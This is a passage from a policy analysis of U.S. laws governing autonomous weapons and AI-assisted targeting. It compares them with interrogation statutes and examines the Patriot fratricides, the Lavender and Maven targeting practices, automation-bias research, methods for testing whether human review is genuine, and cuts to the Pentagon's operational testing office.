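| Who must follow the manual | Military interrogators, unless superiors approved an exception | Anyone questioning a person in Defense Department custody | Every agency holding people in an armed conflict, except law enforcement |
| Who can change the techniques | The department | The department, by revising the manual | The defense secretary, after consulting three other officials, but not to allow force or threats |
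| Who can waive the rule | The department | Nobody, without a new law | Nobody, without a new law |
| Notice of changes | None | None | Publication 30 days before a revision takes effect |
| Penalty for breaking the rule | Military discipline or existing criminal law | No new penalty | No new penalty |

Section 1045's notice rule is stronger than the one for Directive 3000.09. Section 1045 requires changes to be published in advance, which gives Congress and outside groups a month to object. The rule for the directive requires only a briefing to the defense committees after a change.

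The law was tested in January 2017, when Donald Trump, who had promised as a candidate to bring back waterboarding, became president. David Cole of the American Civil Liberties Union called the prohibition about as airtight "as is legally possible," in Hot Air's *McCain pledges to fight Donald Trump on torture* (2017). Senator Dianne Feinstein, who had sponsored section 1045 with McCain, thought the periodic review of the manual "might be the only weak part of it." Trump could not restore waterboarding by executive order, and PolicyRisk's *The Public Health and Welfare*, a copy of the code from 2026, still contains the section. The statute may not have been the only obstacle, since Trump's first defense secretary, James Mattis, also opposed torture.

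### Freezing a text or following its revisions

When Congress writes a policy into law by reference, it can freeze one edition or bind the department to whatever the policy later contains. The 2005 Act bound the department to later versions. Obama's order froze the edition of September 6, 2006. Section 1045 combines the two methods by adopting the manual in effect on November 25, 2015, "or any similar successor," and prohibiting revisions that would allow the use or threat of force.

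If a law required the military to follow Directive 3000.09, the department could still legally exempt the radar-hunting drone from senior review by redefining target selection. Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act avoids this by naming the 2023 version. But if part of that version proved unworkable, the department would have to keep following that part until Congress passed a new law.

The combined method looks better for weapons, because officials could update technical rules without weakening the main protection. But it requires a minimum that people can recognize. "No force or threats" leaves some room for argument, but much less than "appropriate levels of human judgment." Congress would need something similarly concrete for the drone, such as a rule that no revision may let it attack a radar an operator has not designated.

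Section 1045 is also weakly drafted because it sets no deadline for the first review. It requires only that the department complete the review "not sooner than three years" after enactment. The Department of Defense later announced that it had begun the review. The announcement uses a job title that Congress created in December 2019, so it came at least four years after enactment. It is unclear what the review concluded. A law that ordered periodic reviews of weapons rules should set a deadline for the department to publish each result.

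### What is known about compliance

In May 2021 a group of human rights organizations asked the department to tighten the manual. One of the group's leaders, Scott Roehm of the Center for Victims of Torture, told Army Times that the changes were not needed to stop any known current activity. His statement is fairly good evidence against ongoing abuse, because the group had good reason to publicize any abuses it knew about, but it covers only what outsiders could learn.

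The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Oversight of Intelligence Interrogation Approaches and Techniques* (2019) examined the Pentagon's intelligence office and three military commands. It concluded that the office "cannot ensure" that interrogators were using approved methods. The office had surveyed the commands in 2013 but lacked the money to verify their answers, and its 2017 assessment left out their interrogation programs.

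Southern Command, which is responsible for Guantánamo, met the requirements. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had not given its headquarters staff access to all the interrogation records they were supposed to check. Special Operations Command had an outdated policy. The inspectors' findings show that 13 years after Congress made the manual binding, the responsible office still had no reliable way to know whether anyone was using forbidden techniques. The inspectors were evaluating supervision, so their findings are not evidence that anyone used such a technique.

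Critics also dispute whether the manual is strict enough, which an inspection for compliance could not settle. Its Appendix M permits "separation," which keeps a detainee away from other prisoners. A United Nations committee objected to using goggles and earmuffs to separate detainees and to the minimum of four hours' sleep, according to Juneau Empire's *Torture is illegal, but there’s the issue of Appendix M*. The State Department replied that the sleep rule would not permit 40 hours of continuous questioning with four hours of sleep on either side. In its *Sixth periodic report submitted by the United States of America* (2022), the U.S. government told the committee that interrogators may not combine separation with abuse, including abusive sleep deprivation.

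### Funds, discipline and inspectors

Neither interrogation statute created a penalty, so enforcement depends on powers that already existed. The same would be true of most of the 2026 weapons bills.

Congress's strongest power is over money. The Constitution allows the government to spend only what Congress has appropriated, and in 1973 Congress ended American combat in Indochina by cutting off funds after August 15. Officials who spend money that Congress has withheld can face discipline and, if they do so willfully, criminal charges, although prosecutors almost never bring them. A ban on buying or fielding the radar-hunting drone without a completed review would be relatively easy to enforce, because auditors can trace a contract. A ban on spending money to launch it improperly would be much harder to enforce, because the military would already own the drone and one flight costs too little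 to stand out in the accounts.

Military discipline applies to individual weapon launches. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for the armed forces, punishes people who disobey lawful orders or neglect their duties. The Department of Defense can therefore put a statute into practice by turning it into orders for each rank. Its directive on interrogations allows only trained and certified interrogators to conduct them.

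However, discipline tends to stop at the lower ranks. PBS (2009) reported that 11 soldiers had been convicted over Abu Ghraib and five officers disciplined. One of those officers, Janis Karpinski, argued that people in uniform had become scapegoats for the administration's policies. Courts-martial do not try the civilian officials who approve a policy or a weapon. And if the law requires only "appropriate" judgment, it would be hard to convict a commander of neglecting that duty by launching the drone after a quick look at the map.

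The Detainee Treatment Act also gives interrogators of suspected terrorists a defense if the practice they used was officially authorized, they did not know it was unlawful, and a person of ordinary sense would not have known either. Drone operators who relied on an approved mission plan would have a reasonable claim to similar protection. Congress would then need to ensure that whoever approved the plan remained answerable for it.

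Inspectors general can see classified records and report to Congress, which makes them better placed than most outsiders to check compliance with a weapons law. But they can only recommend changes. The defense secretary can also block the Pentagon's inspector general from an inquiry that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if the secretary considers this necessary for national security. The inspector general must then tell Congress. Lawmakers could require inspectors general to review weapons oversight on a fixed schedule and to sample actual missions.

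### Why courts seldom decide such cases

A person who sues in federal court must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. A citizen who thinks the Pentagon is breaking a weapons law does not have standing on that basis alone. Members of Congress usually don't either. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that six members who challenged a budget law lacked standing. The owner of a civilian airport whose radar the drone had destroyed would have a clear injury, but would face other obstacles.

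Under the political question doctrine, courts decline to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. In 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. The owners sued, and in 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to judge whether the attack had been justified. In 2017 the same court dismissed a suit by the families of two men killed in a drone strike in Yemen.

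A precise statute might make courts less likely to dismiss a case. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), which concerned a law on passports for Americans born in Jerusalem, the Supreme Court held that judges can decide whether a statute is valid even when it touches foreign policy. A judge could decide whether an operator designated a particular radar, because that is a question of fact. If the law required only "appropriate" judgment, the judge would have to second-guess a military decision and would be more likely to dismiss the case.

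The airport's owner would also need a law that allowed the suit. Bush's statement denied that the Detainee Treatment Act created a right to sue, and the general law on suing the government for negligence excludes injuries abroad or in wartime combat. Former Abu Ghraib detainees instead sued CACI, a contractor that supplied interrogators. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report April 2026* (2026), they filed in 2008, but it took until November 2024 for a jury to award three of them $42 million. An essay in The Nation (2026) blames judge-made doctrines for shielding national security policy from review.

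Courts can also enforce interrogation rules by excluding evidence obtained unlawfully. In August 2026 a military judge excluded statements by Khalid Shaikh Mohammed, whom the government accuses of planning the September 11 attacks, according to Center for Victims of Torture's *CVT Responds as Key Evidence Derived from Torture is Excluded* (2026). The risk of exclusion gives officials who want to convict a detainee a reason to question him lawfully. This incentive is absent when an autonomous drone destroys a radar, because the military has achieved its aim without needing a court to accept the result.

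A weapons law could still come before a judge if the military prosecuted an operator for refusing to launch. The duty to obey covers only lawful orders, so the operator could argue that the statute prohibited the launch. As a defendant, the operator would not need standing. But few operators would risk a conviction to test an unclear law.

### Congress and the commander in chief

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief. It also gives Congress the power to raise armies, declare war and make "Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces."

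Congress's strongest argument rests on its constitutional power to make rules for regulating the armed forces, which would cover a general rule about which weapons they may use and who must control them. The courts have enforced limits set by Congress even in wartime. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress allowed the Navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. Captain George Little, following broader instructions from the executive, seized a ship coming from a French port, and in *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the Supreme Court made him pay damages. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court struck down President George W. Bush's military tribunals at Guantánamo because they broke rules that Congress had set. Congress also decides what weapons the military can buy, and it has made developing biological weapons a crime. If Congress can deny commanders a weapon altogether,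 it should be able to supply one on the condition that a person choose its targets.

The president's strongest argument is that choosing how to attack an enemy is the core of military command. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), Chief Justice Salmon Chase, a strong defender of Congress's war powers, accepted that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns." A rule that forced the drone to turn back when jamming began could decide the outcome of a battle no legislator had foreseen, and the president, who is responsible for the troops' safety, could not make an exception.

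This argument is stronger for weapons than it was for interrogation. In August 2002 the Justice Department advised that Congress could no more regulate the interrogation of enemy fighters than it could dictate tactics on the battlefield. The department withdrew that opinion in 2004, but many people who rejected its view of interrogation would still agree that Congress cannot dictate battlefield tactics.

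Congress probably has the stronger argument as long as it writes general rules in advance. Requirements for testing, design, records and reports are easy to defend. A rule about what a commander must do during an attack is more open to challenge, especially if it has no exception for emergencies. Congress could reduce that risk by regulating the weapon instead. A ban on fielding any drone that can choose new targets after losing its link would have much the same effect as an order to break off each attack, but it would look like a decision about equipment rather than the conduct of a battle.

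### Custody and combat

An interrogation takes place in a building that the United States controls. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General (2019), an interrogator first writes a plan and submits it to a senior interrogator for approval. Two of the 18 approaches, and the single additional technique, need further permission. Afterward the interrogator records why they chose an approach, how well it worked and how the detainee behaved. Congress has also required the military to record interrogations at its main detention sites. The Department of Defense's *Videotaping or Otherwise Electronically Recording Strategic Intelligence Interrogations of Persons* put that requirement into effect. The Red Cross can visit, and the detainee may later testify.

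An inspector who doubts an interrogator's report can interview the detainee or examine the room, but may have only data that the military collected to check a report of an attack by the radar-hunting drone. The drone attacks in territory that the enemy may hold and destroys itself along with the radar, and the people best able to describe the attack may be dead. No neutral organization can watch the operator's screen, and if the link has failed, the operator may not know what happened either. The drone can also find and destroy a radar in less time than a supervisor would need to read an interrogation plan.

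Compliance with the interrogation rules is also easier to check, because an inspector can compare what an interrogator did with a public list of 19 methods. There is no comparable list of acceptable ways to supervise a drone. Many interrogators also considered coercion useless or harmful, so they gave up little that they valued under McCain's law. A ban on attacks without a radio link would take away an ability that commanders want.

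The closest parallel is a senior interrogator's approval of an interrogation plan. Before a launch, a commander could similarly record the search area, the time limit, the permitted targets and the location of any airport, and a second officer could approve the record. This would take minutes and create evidence before the drone left the ground. The record would show what the commander knew and intended, but not whether anyone was still watching when the drone chose its target.

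## How closely people supervised Patriot missiles and AI-generated target lists

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot air defense system shot down a British Tornado jet and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crews were at their screens and could have held their fire. Two decades later, Israeli intelligence officers reportedly approved people on an AI-generated list as targets after spending about 20 seconds on each. A person was formally in control in both cases, so either practice could have satisfied a law that required only human supervision or human approval.

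### The Tornado and the F/A-18

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. By the Pentagon's definitions, the battery is roughly a semi-autonomous weapon in the first mode and an operator-supervised one in the second.

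On the night of March 22, 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait fired at a friendly Tornado jet that was descending toward its base. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar display showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly toward them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

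The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes several causes found by the Royal Air Force's inquiry. Programmers had based the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on missiles from around the world, not on those Iraq was known to have, and the criteria were so broad that a descending jet met them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers could reach their headquarters only through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a second kind of query, which all coalition aircraft used.

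If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system." *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. An inspector who checked only whether the soldiers had followed their orders would have found nothing wrong.

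After that accident, commanders let batteries stay in automatic mode but required them to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On April 2, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track near Karbala, in central Iraq. Two batteries and a command center all mistook an F/A-18 for an incoming missile. Each one's report made the others "increasingly confident," according to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

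The accounts differ on whether anyone then decided to fire. The Post reported that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only to prepare. The batteries under the officer's command were in automatic mode, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile where the software had predicted one, but its seeker detected the Navy jet. If Hawley is right, the precaution meant to give people a second look triggered the launch, and an investigator could find a human order to launch even though nobody had intended one.

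Hawley adds that an Army board recommended a reprimand for that officer because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no discipline was warranted.

### What the reviews found about training

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defense in the war a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. But the system's operating method was "largely automatic," and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach was designed for heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq those nine missiles arrived among some 41,000 coalition flights.

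That ratio makes even accurate software hard to trust. If it mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 flights, alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. Patriots actually shot down two of the 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, but those two made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements by American batteries.

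The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. In an earlier briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied." *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes an Army board that criticized "rote drills" and called the system "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard."

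Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. For about 20 years the Pentagon had required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it, and in his experience officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the console. The Army changed its training after 2003 and began teaching crews to question the software's labels. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

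The problem recurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two Navy F/A-18s during a Houthi attack and hit one, as The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts. The jet had been mistaken for a cruise missile. This time investigators blamed the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent," according to Task & Purpose. So a reviewer with full access can judge whether a decision was sound as well as whether it was legal, at least when one identifiable officer made it.

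### How the 2026 bills would treat a Patriot battery

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Patriot among weapons that can select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. Most of the 2026 bills would still exempt a supervised Patriot battery from at least some of their rules.

| Rule | What the exemption removes | Effect on a Patriot battery defending a base |
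|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The two senior reviews | Exempt from them when supervised against sudden or massed attacks; the human judgment and testing rules remain |
| Gillibrand's bill | The ban on autonomous weapons | Probably allowed for an approved area and period, but a senior official must still approve it in writing |
| Coons-Reed bill | Oversight policy, monitoring duty, reviews and testing | Exempt from almost everything except the ban on lethal force without appropriate judgment |
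| HALO Act, local defense | The two senior reviews | Not exempt if its engagement zone includes dense population or essential civilian infrastructure |
| HALO Act, time-critical defense | Design rules, reviews and prohibited uses | Probably not exempt, since Patriot can also engage aircraft and may foreseeably kill their crews |
| House bill | All three of its procedures | Exempt in either mode, whatever it shoots at |

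Senator Kelly's bill also protects supervised weapons that intercept incoming threats. Without that clause, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might not have met his standard, which requires that operators be able to understand the circumstances as well as intervene. The crew could intervene, but without its communications equipment it had little chance of understanding what was in the sky.

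The exemption in the U.S. House's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) is the broadest because it covers any "United States missile defense system," not just the act of shooting at a missile. The bill would not apply even to a Patriot crew that knowingly fired at a crewed aircraft. In the U.S. Senate, the Coons-Reed bill would exempt supervised interceptors from the monitoring requirement, even though they are treated leniently because people monitor them.

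The HALO Act, also in the U.S. Senate, handles this better. Its exemption for time-critical defense excludes attacks that could foreseeably kill or seriously injure someone, and applies only if there is too little time for a person to authorize each engagement. The exemption also leaves the testing section in force. However, the text exempts "unmanned aircraft systems" when it presumably means defenses against them, which needs to be corrected.

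In both 2003 accidents, the software had already labeled an aircraft as a missile. An exemption for shooting at missiles would therefore also relax the rules when that label is wrong. A crew with one minute to decide cannot deliberate for long, but the Army chose its training, classification criteria and launcher procedures long before then. Congress could keep those under review without slowing interceptions.

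### Lavender and the 20-second approval

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published *'Lavender': The AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza*. Its reporter, Yuval Abraham, anonymously interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described a program called Lavender that scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects.

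According to these officers, the army approved wide use of the list about two weeks into the war, after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding the program about 90 percent accurate. People listed by mistake reportedly included police officers, rescue workers, relatives of militants and people with the same name as a militant. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also reported that, early in the war, the army allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

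If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The army did not attack everyone Lavender marked, so this is not a count of wrongful deaths. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. The reported check, confirming that the target was male, was unlikely to catch the program's typical mistakes. It would catch a woman carrying a militant's phone, but not a male police officer or a man who shares a militant's name.

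The Israeli military denied this account and said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that an attack was lawful.

The two accounts differ partly because the military described what its rules required, while the officers described what they did under pressure. Testimony from six officers with direct experience is substantial evidence that some units worked this way, but it cannot establish how common the practice was. Records of the time spent on each name and how many names analysts rejected could largely settle the question, but the military has not released them.

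### Maven and American strikes in 2026

The best-documented account of AI-assisted targeting in American operations is the Pentagon's June 2026 court filing on Grok and Maven. It described 2,000 targets in 96 hours, an average of about one every three minutes across the whole campaign. That average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a decision, because many people work at once and planners may have prepared some of the targets years earlier.

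O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that Claude was used in the capture of Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro in January and on the first day of the Iran campaign. They also cite a New Yorker report that a person needed four clicks in Maven to go from identifying a target to destroying it. The number of clicks does not show how long the person spent studying the target.

The Army had been aiming for speed before the war. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises. The corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, and found that about 20 people could match the work of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 in 2003. If 20 people made all 1,000 decisions themselves, they would have an average of 72 seconds for each.

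More time for review might not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, which O'Shaughnessy and Oyer say killed 175 people, mostly young girls. Kevin Baker, an outside technology scholar, argued that the target data was out of date because the building had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016 at the latest. He blamed the people who had failed to update a database and those who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal." If Baker is right, an officer could have studied the same record for an hour and still approved the attack.

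### Why a law about weapons misses the list

Senator Kelly's bill, like the Pentagon's directive, covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets. Lavender and Maven propose targets but do not engage them. A person approves each target, and a pilot or an ordinary guided missile carries out the attack. A lawyer could truthfully report that no autonomous weapon took part, even if the person approved every proposal without reading it. Just Security observes that much of the public debate has likewise focused on autonomous weapons.

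The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons may mean little in practice. Suppose the Air Force moves the radar-hunting drone's recognition software to a headquarters, where it picks out the same radars from the same signals. An officer clicks "approve" after five seconds, and the drone flies to the radar. Because a person has now selected the target, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Strict rules that covered only the drone would give the military a reason to add an approval step, even if the officer approved targets without thinking.

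Drafters have a practical reason to leave such software out, because staff officers use programs to translate intercepts, sort photographs and draw maps, and a weapons review for each would take years. But Congress could cover a narrower group of programs. Section 1647 of the Senate committee's defense bill includes software used in lethal targeting. Gillibrand's Senate bill classes "target recommendation for lethal operations" as a high-consequence use of AI. An official ranked at least as high as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve that use in writing after tests, legal review and training. The department would normally have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before first use and identify the accountable decision-makers.

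The HALO Act's exemption for software that only identifies potential targets would cover a program that just listed names, but perhaps not one that also ranked them. Gillibrand's provision concerns the approval of the software, so Congress would learn which official was answerable for a program like Lavender, but not how many seconds its users spent on each target.

### Experiments on automation bias

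Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's answer more than the evidence justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment on this bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz had earlier led the Pentagon office that revised Directive 3000.09.

Participants decided whether an airplane in an image belonged to their own side or the enemy. After they gave a first answer, some received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI program, described with varying degrees of confidence. Participants could then change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn measured how often they switched and compared this with participants' knowledge and experience of AI.

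People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to defer to it, and the effect leveled off among people who knew a lot. A military that gives everyone a short course on AI may therefore produce more deference than if it gave them none. But the participants were members of the public identifying pictures, with no training as operators and no lives at stake.

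Holbrook and colleagues (2024) made the decision feel more serious in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments with more than 500 participants in total, people saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then recalled how one of them had been marked and decided whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random. When it disagreed, participants reversed themselves more than half the time in the first experiment and about two-thirds of the time in the second, which made them less accurate. However, the images were deliberately hard to remember, and people who are unsure have some reason to accept advice from a source they believe is competent.

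Experience reduces people's tendency to follow a computer's wrong suggestions, but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI program, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. Because the participants were professionals doing their normal job, the study is more relevant to trained targeting officers than a survey of the public would be.

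In three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people did not defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Officers might therefore be just as inclined to approve targets from a human analyst as from Maven. But an analyst who takes an hour to find a target cannot send hundreds of them to one officer in a day. Together, the experiments support testing particular teams with particular software, because deference varied so much with experience and the task.

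### Measuring whether a review is real

Suppose software at a headquarters proposes 400 radars for attack in one day. The officers don't know that 40 of the radars are civilian. Two teams separately review the full list. Each team spends 20 hours of staff time and rejects 40 radars.

| | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per radar | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Radars rejected | 40 of 400 (10 percent) | 40 of 400 (10 percent) |
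| Civilian radars rejected | 36 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Military radars rejected | 4 of 360 | 36 of 360 |
| Civilian radars approved for attack | 4 | 36 |

The careless team rejects one radar in ten regardless of the evidence, perhaps because its commander knows that inspectors expect about that many rejections. It looks identical to the careful team by the two simplest measures, but it would approve nine times as many attacks on civilian radars.

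Time per decision is useful mainly for finding reviews that were too short to be real, since nobody can examine a photograph, a signal and a map in five seconds. An average can hide such reviews. The careless team could average three minutes by spending 20 seconds on each of 360 radars and 27 minutes on each of the other 40. The median, or middle value, would reveal this because it would be 20 seconds. But once officers knew that inspectors were checking the median, they could leave each file open on the screen while they did something else. A short review can also be adequate if an analyst spent the previous afternoon preparing the file.

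When software is known to make many mistakes, a rejection rate near zero suggests that officers are approving its output with little scrutiny. If Lavender was wrong about one name in ten, officers who rejected one in a thousand were almost certainly missing most of its errors. But careful officers with excellent software would also reject few names, as would a team whose analysts remove the doubtful cases first. The rate is easier to interpret when someone independently checks a random sample of the approvals, though in wartime the facts may not be known for months.

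Testers can tell the two teams apart by planting false targets. In an exercise, they could mix 20 civilian radars and 20 military ones into the list and keep the correct answers to themselves. The careful team would probably reject about 18 of the civilian radars and none of the military ones. The careless team would reject about two of each. Testers need both kinds because a team could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everything. They would judge each team by the gap between its two rejection rates, which is about 90 percentage points for the careful team and about zero for the careless one.

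Even this measure can mislead. Twenty false targets are a small sample, and a team that catches 18 of them might have a true catch rate from about 68 to 99 percent. The planted targets may also be easier to catch than the software's real mistakes. Suppose 10 of the 40 civilian radars stand at airports marked on every map, while the other 30 appear as military because of an outdated database. A team that catches 90 percent of the airport radars and 20 percent of the others would find 15 and approve attacks on 25. If testers planted only airport radars, they would report a catch rate of 90 percent, although the team's real rate was 38 percent.

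People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images that imitated airport baggage scans. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. An exercise in which half the targets are false would therefore overstate how well officers catch rare mistakes. Officers would also be more alert if they knew they were being tested.

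Airport security services have addressed part of this problem by inserting pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images during ordinary shifts. A targeting unit could similarly add fake targets to its daily list, but its software would need a reliable block to keep them from ever being sent to a weapon. Until it had one, surprise exercises would be safer. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board called for training scenarios with "unbriefed surprises" after the Patriot accidents. In later tests, he saw crews make mistakes mostly when they met something they had not rehearsed.

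The HALO Act comes closest to requiring such an exercise. Under the U.S. Senate text, testing "may include" how operators respond, to ensure they have enough time for judgment and can reject the software's suggestions. Congress could change "may" to "shall," require planted targets modeled on mistakes the software has made, and have the results reported separately for false and genuine targets.

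## What weapons testing can prove, and who does the testing

Exercises with planted false targets need a designer who has no stake in the software passing. The Coons-Reed bill, the HALO Act, Senator Kelly's bill and the Senate committee's draft all rely on the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) for this and most other testing of autonomous weapons. The Defense Department cut the director's staff sharply in 2025, a year before senators proposed these new duties.

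### An office outside the weapons programs

Engineers use developmental tests to check whether a weapon meets its technical specifications. In operational tests, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions that resemble combat. The military services run most operational tests. For the most important ones, the director's office approves the plans, observes the tests and writes its own evaluation.

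Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed its tests. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, recounted this history in an August letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Senator Warren's office, 2026). A service that has spent years on a weapon has reasons to interpret the test results favorably, so Congress gave the director some protection from the services and the rest of the Pentagon.

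According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, the president must choose the director for fitness rather than politics and must give Congress the reasons for any removal. The director can speak to the secretary without anyone's permission. The U.S. Code gives the director access to all department records the job requires and calls for an annual report on the department's operational tests.

A major weapon cannot go into full production until the director has reported on its tests, but the secretary can buy it even if the report is damning. Kelly's proposed certificate, which the Senate committee dropped, would have given the director a veto over unsupervised weapons.

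The legal protections also matter less when the job is vacant. In May 2025, Hegseth replaced the acting director with Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Quade was still "performing the duties of" the director in March 2026, when he signed DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). A secretary who can assign someone to those duties can presumably replace that person without the president having to explain why to Congress.

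### The cuts and the reasons for them

Hegseth ordered the cuts in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo dated May 27. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The memo estimated that the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year. Hegseth also put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave and ended its contractor support within seven days.

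The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| | Before the cuts | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian positions | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Positions in the air warfare team | 14 | 4 | 6 |

Warren and Norcross cite GAO for a higher starting figure of 126 positions, which may include staff missing from the table. On either figure, the office had recovered only part of its loss by January. The air warfare team would probably oversee the Air Force's radar-hunting drone.

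The office oversaw 265 weapons programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO attributed the drop to several factors, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it. But according to GAO's summary, the remaining employees had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. They also went about two months without access to a contractor's central store of test data.

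The department has a reasonable argument that testing should be faster. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the practices of leading companies and made 13 recommendations, mostly to modernize the department's testing. Those companies test repeatedly during development and involve testers early. But that approach requires testers throughout a program. According to Warren and Norcross, the department had not acted on any of the 13 recommendations by August 2026 and had still not provided any analysis to justify the cuts.

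Fast-track programs are a particular concern for autonomous weapons. The "middle tier of acquisition" lets the services field new equipment sooner by skipping some of the usual steps (Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). In February 2026 the testing office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programs, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more. GAO reported a concern that the services might be using fast-track programs to avoid operational testing. The radar-hunting drone would be a natural candidate for a fast-track program.

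The Coons-Reed bill and the HALO Act would both require testing "regardless of the acquisition pathway," which would close that gap for the weapons they cover. Requiring the work by law would also weaken the argument for cutting it, since Hegseth's memo targeted functions that no law required. But either bill would send many more programs to an office that is already understaffed.

### Congress's response

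In December 2025 Congress required the secretary to request "sufficient" funding each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The 2027 budget request would nevertheless cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. The law sets no minimum, so the department can say the smaller amount is sufficient. The same kind of dispute can arise over "appropriate" judgment. Congress could avoid the funding dispute by specifying a number of staff, and it can always appropriate more than the department requests.

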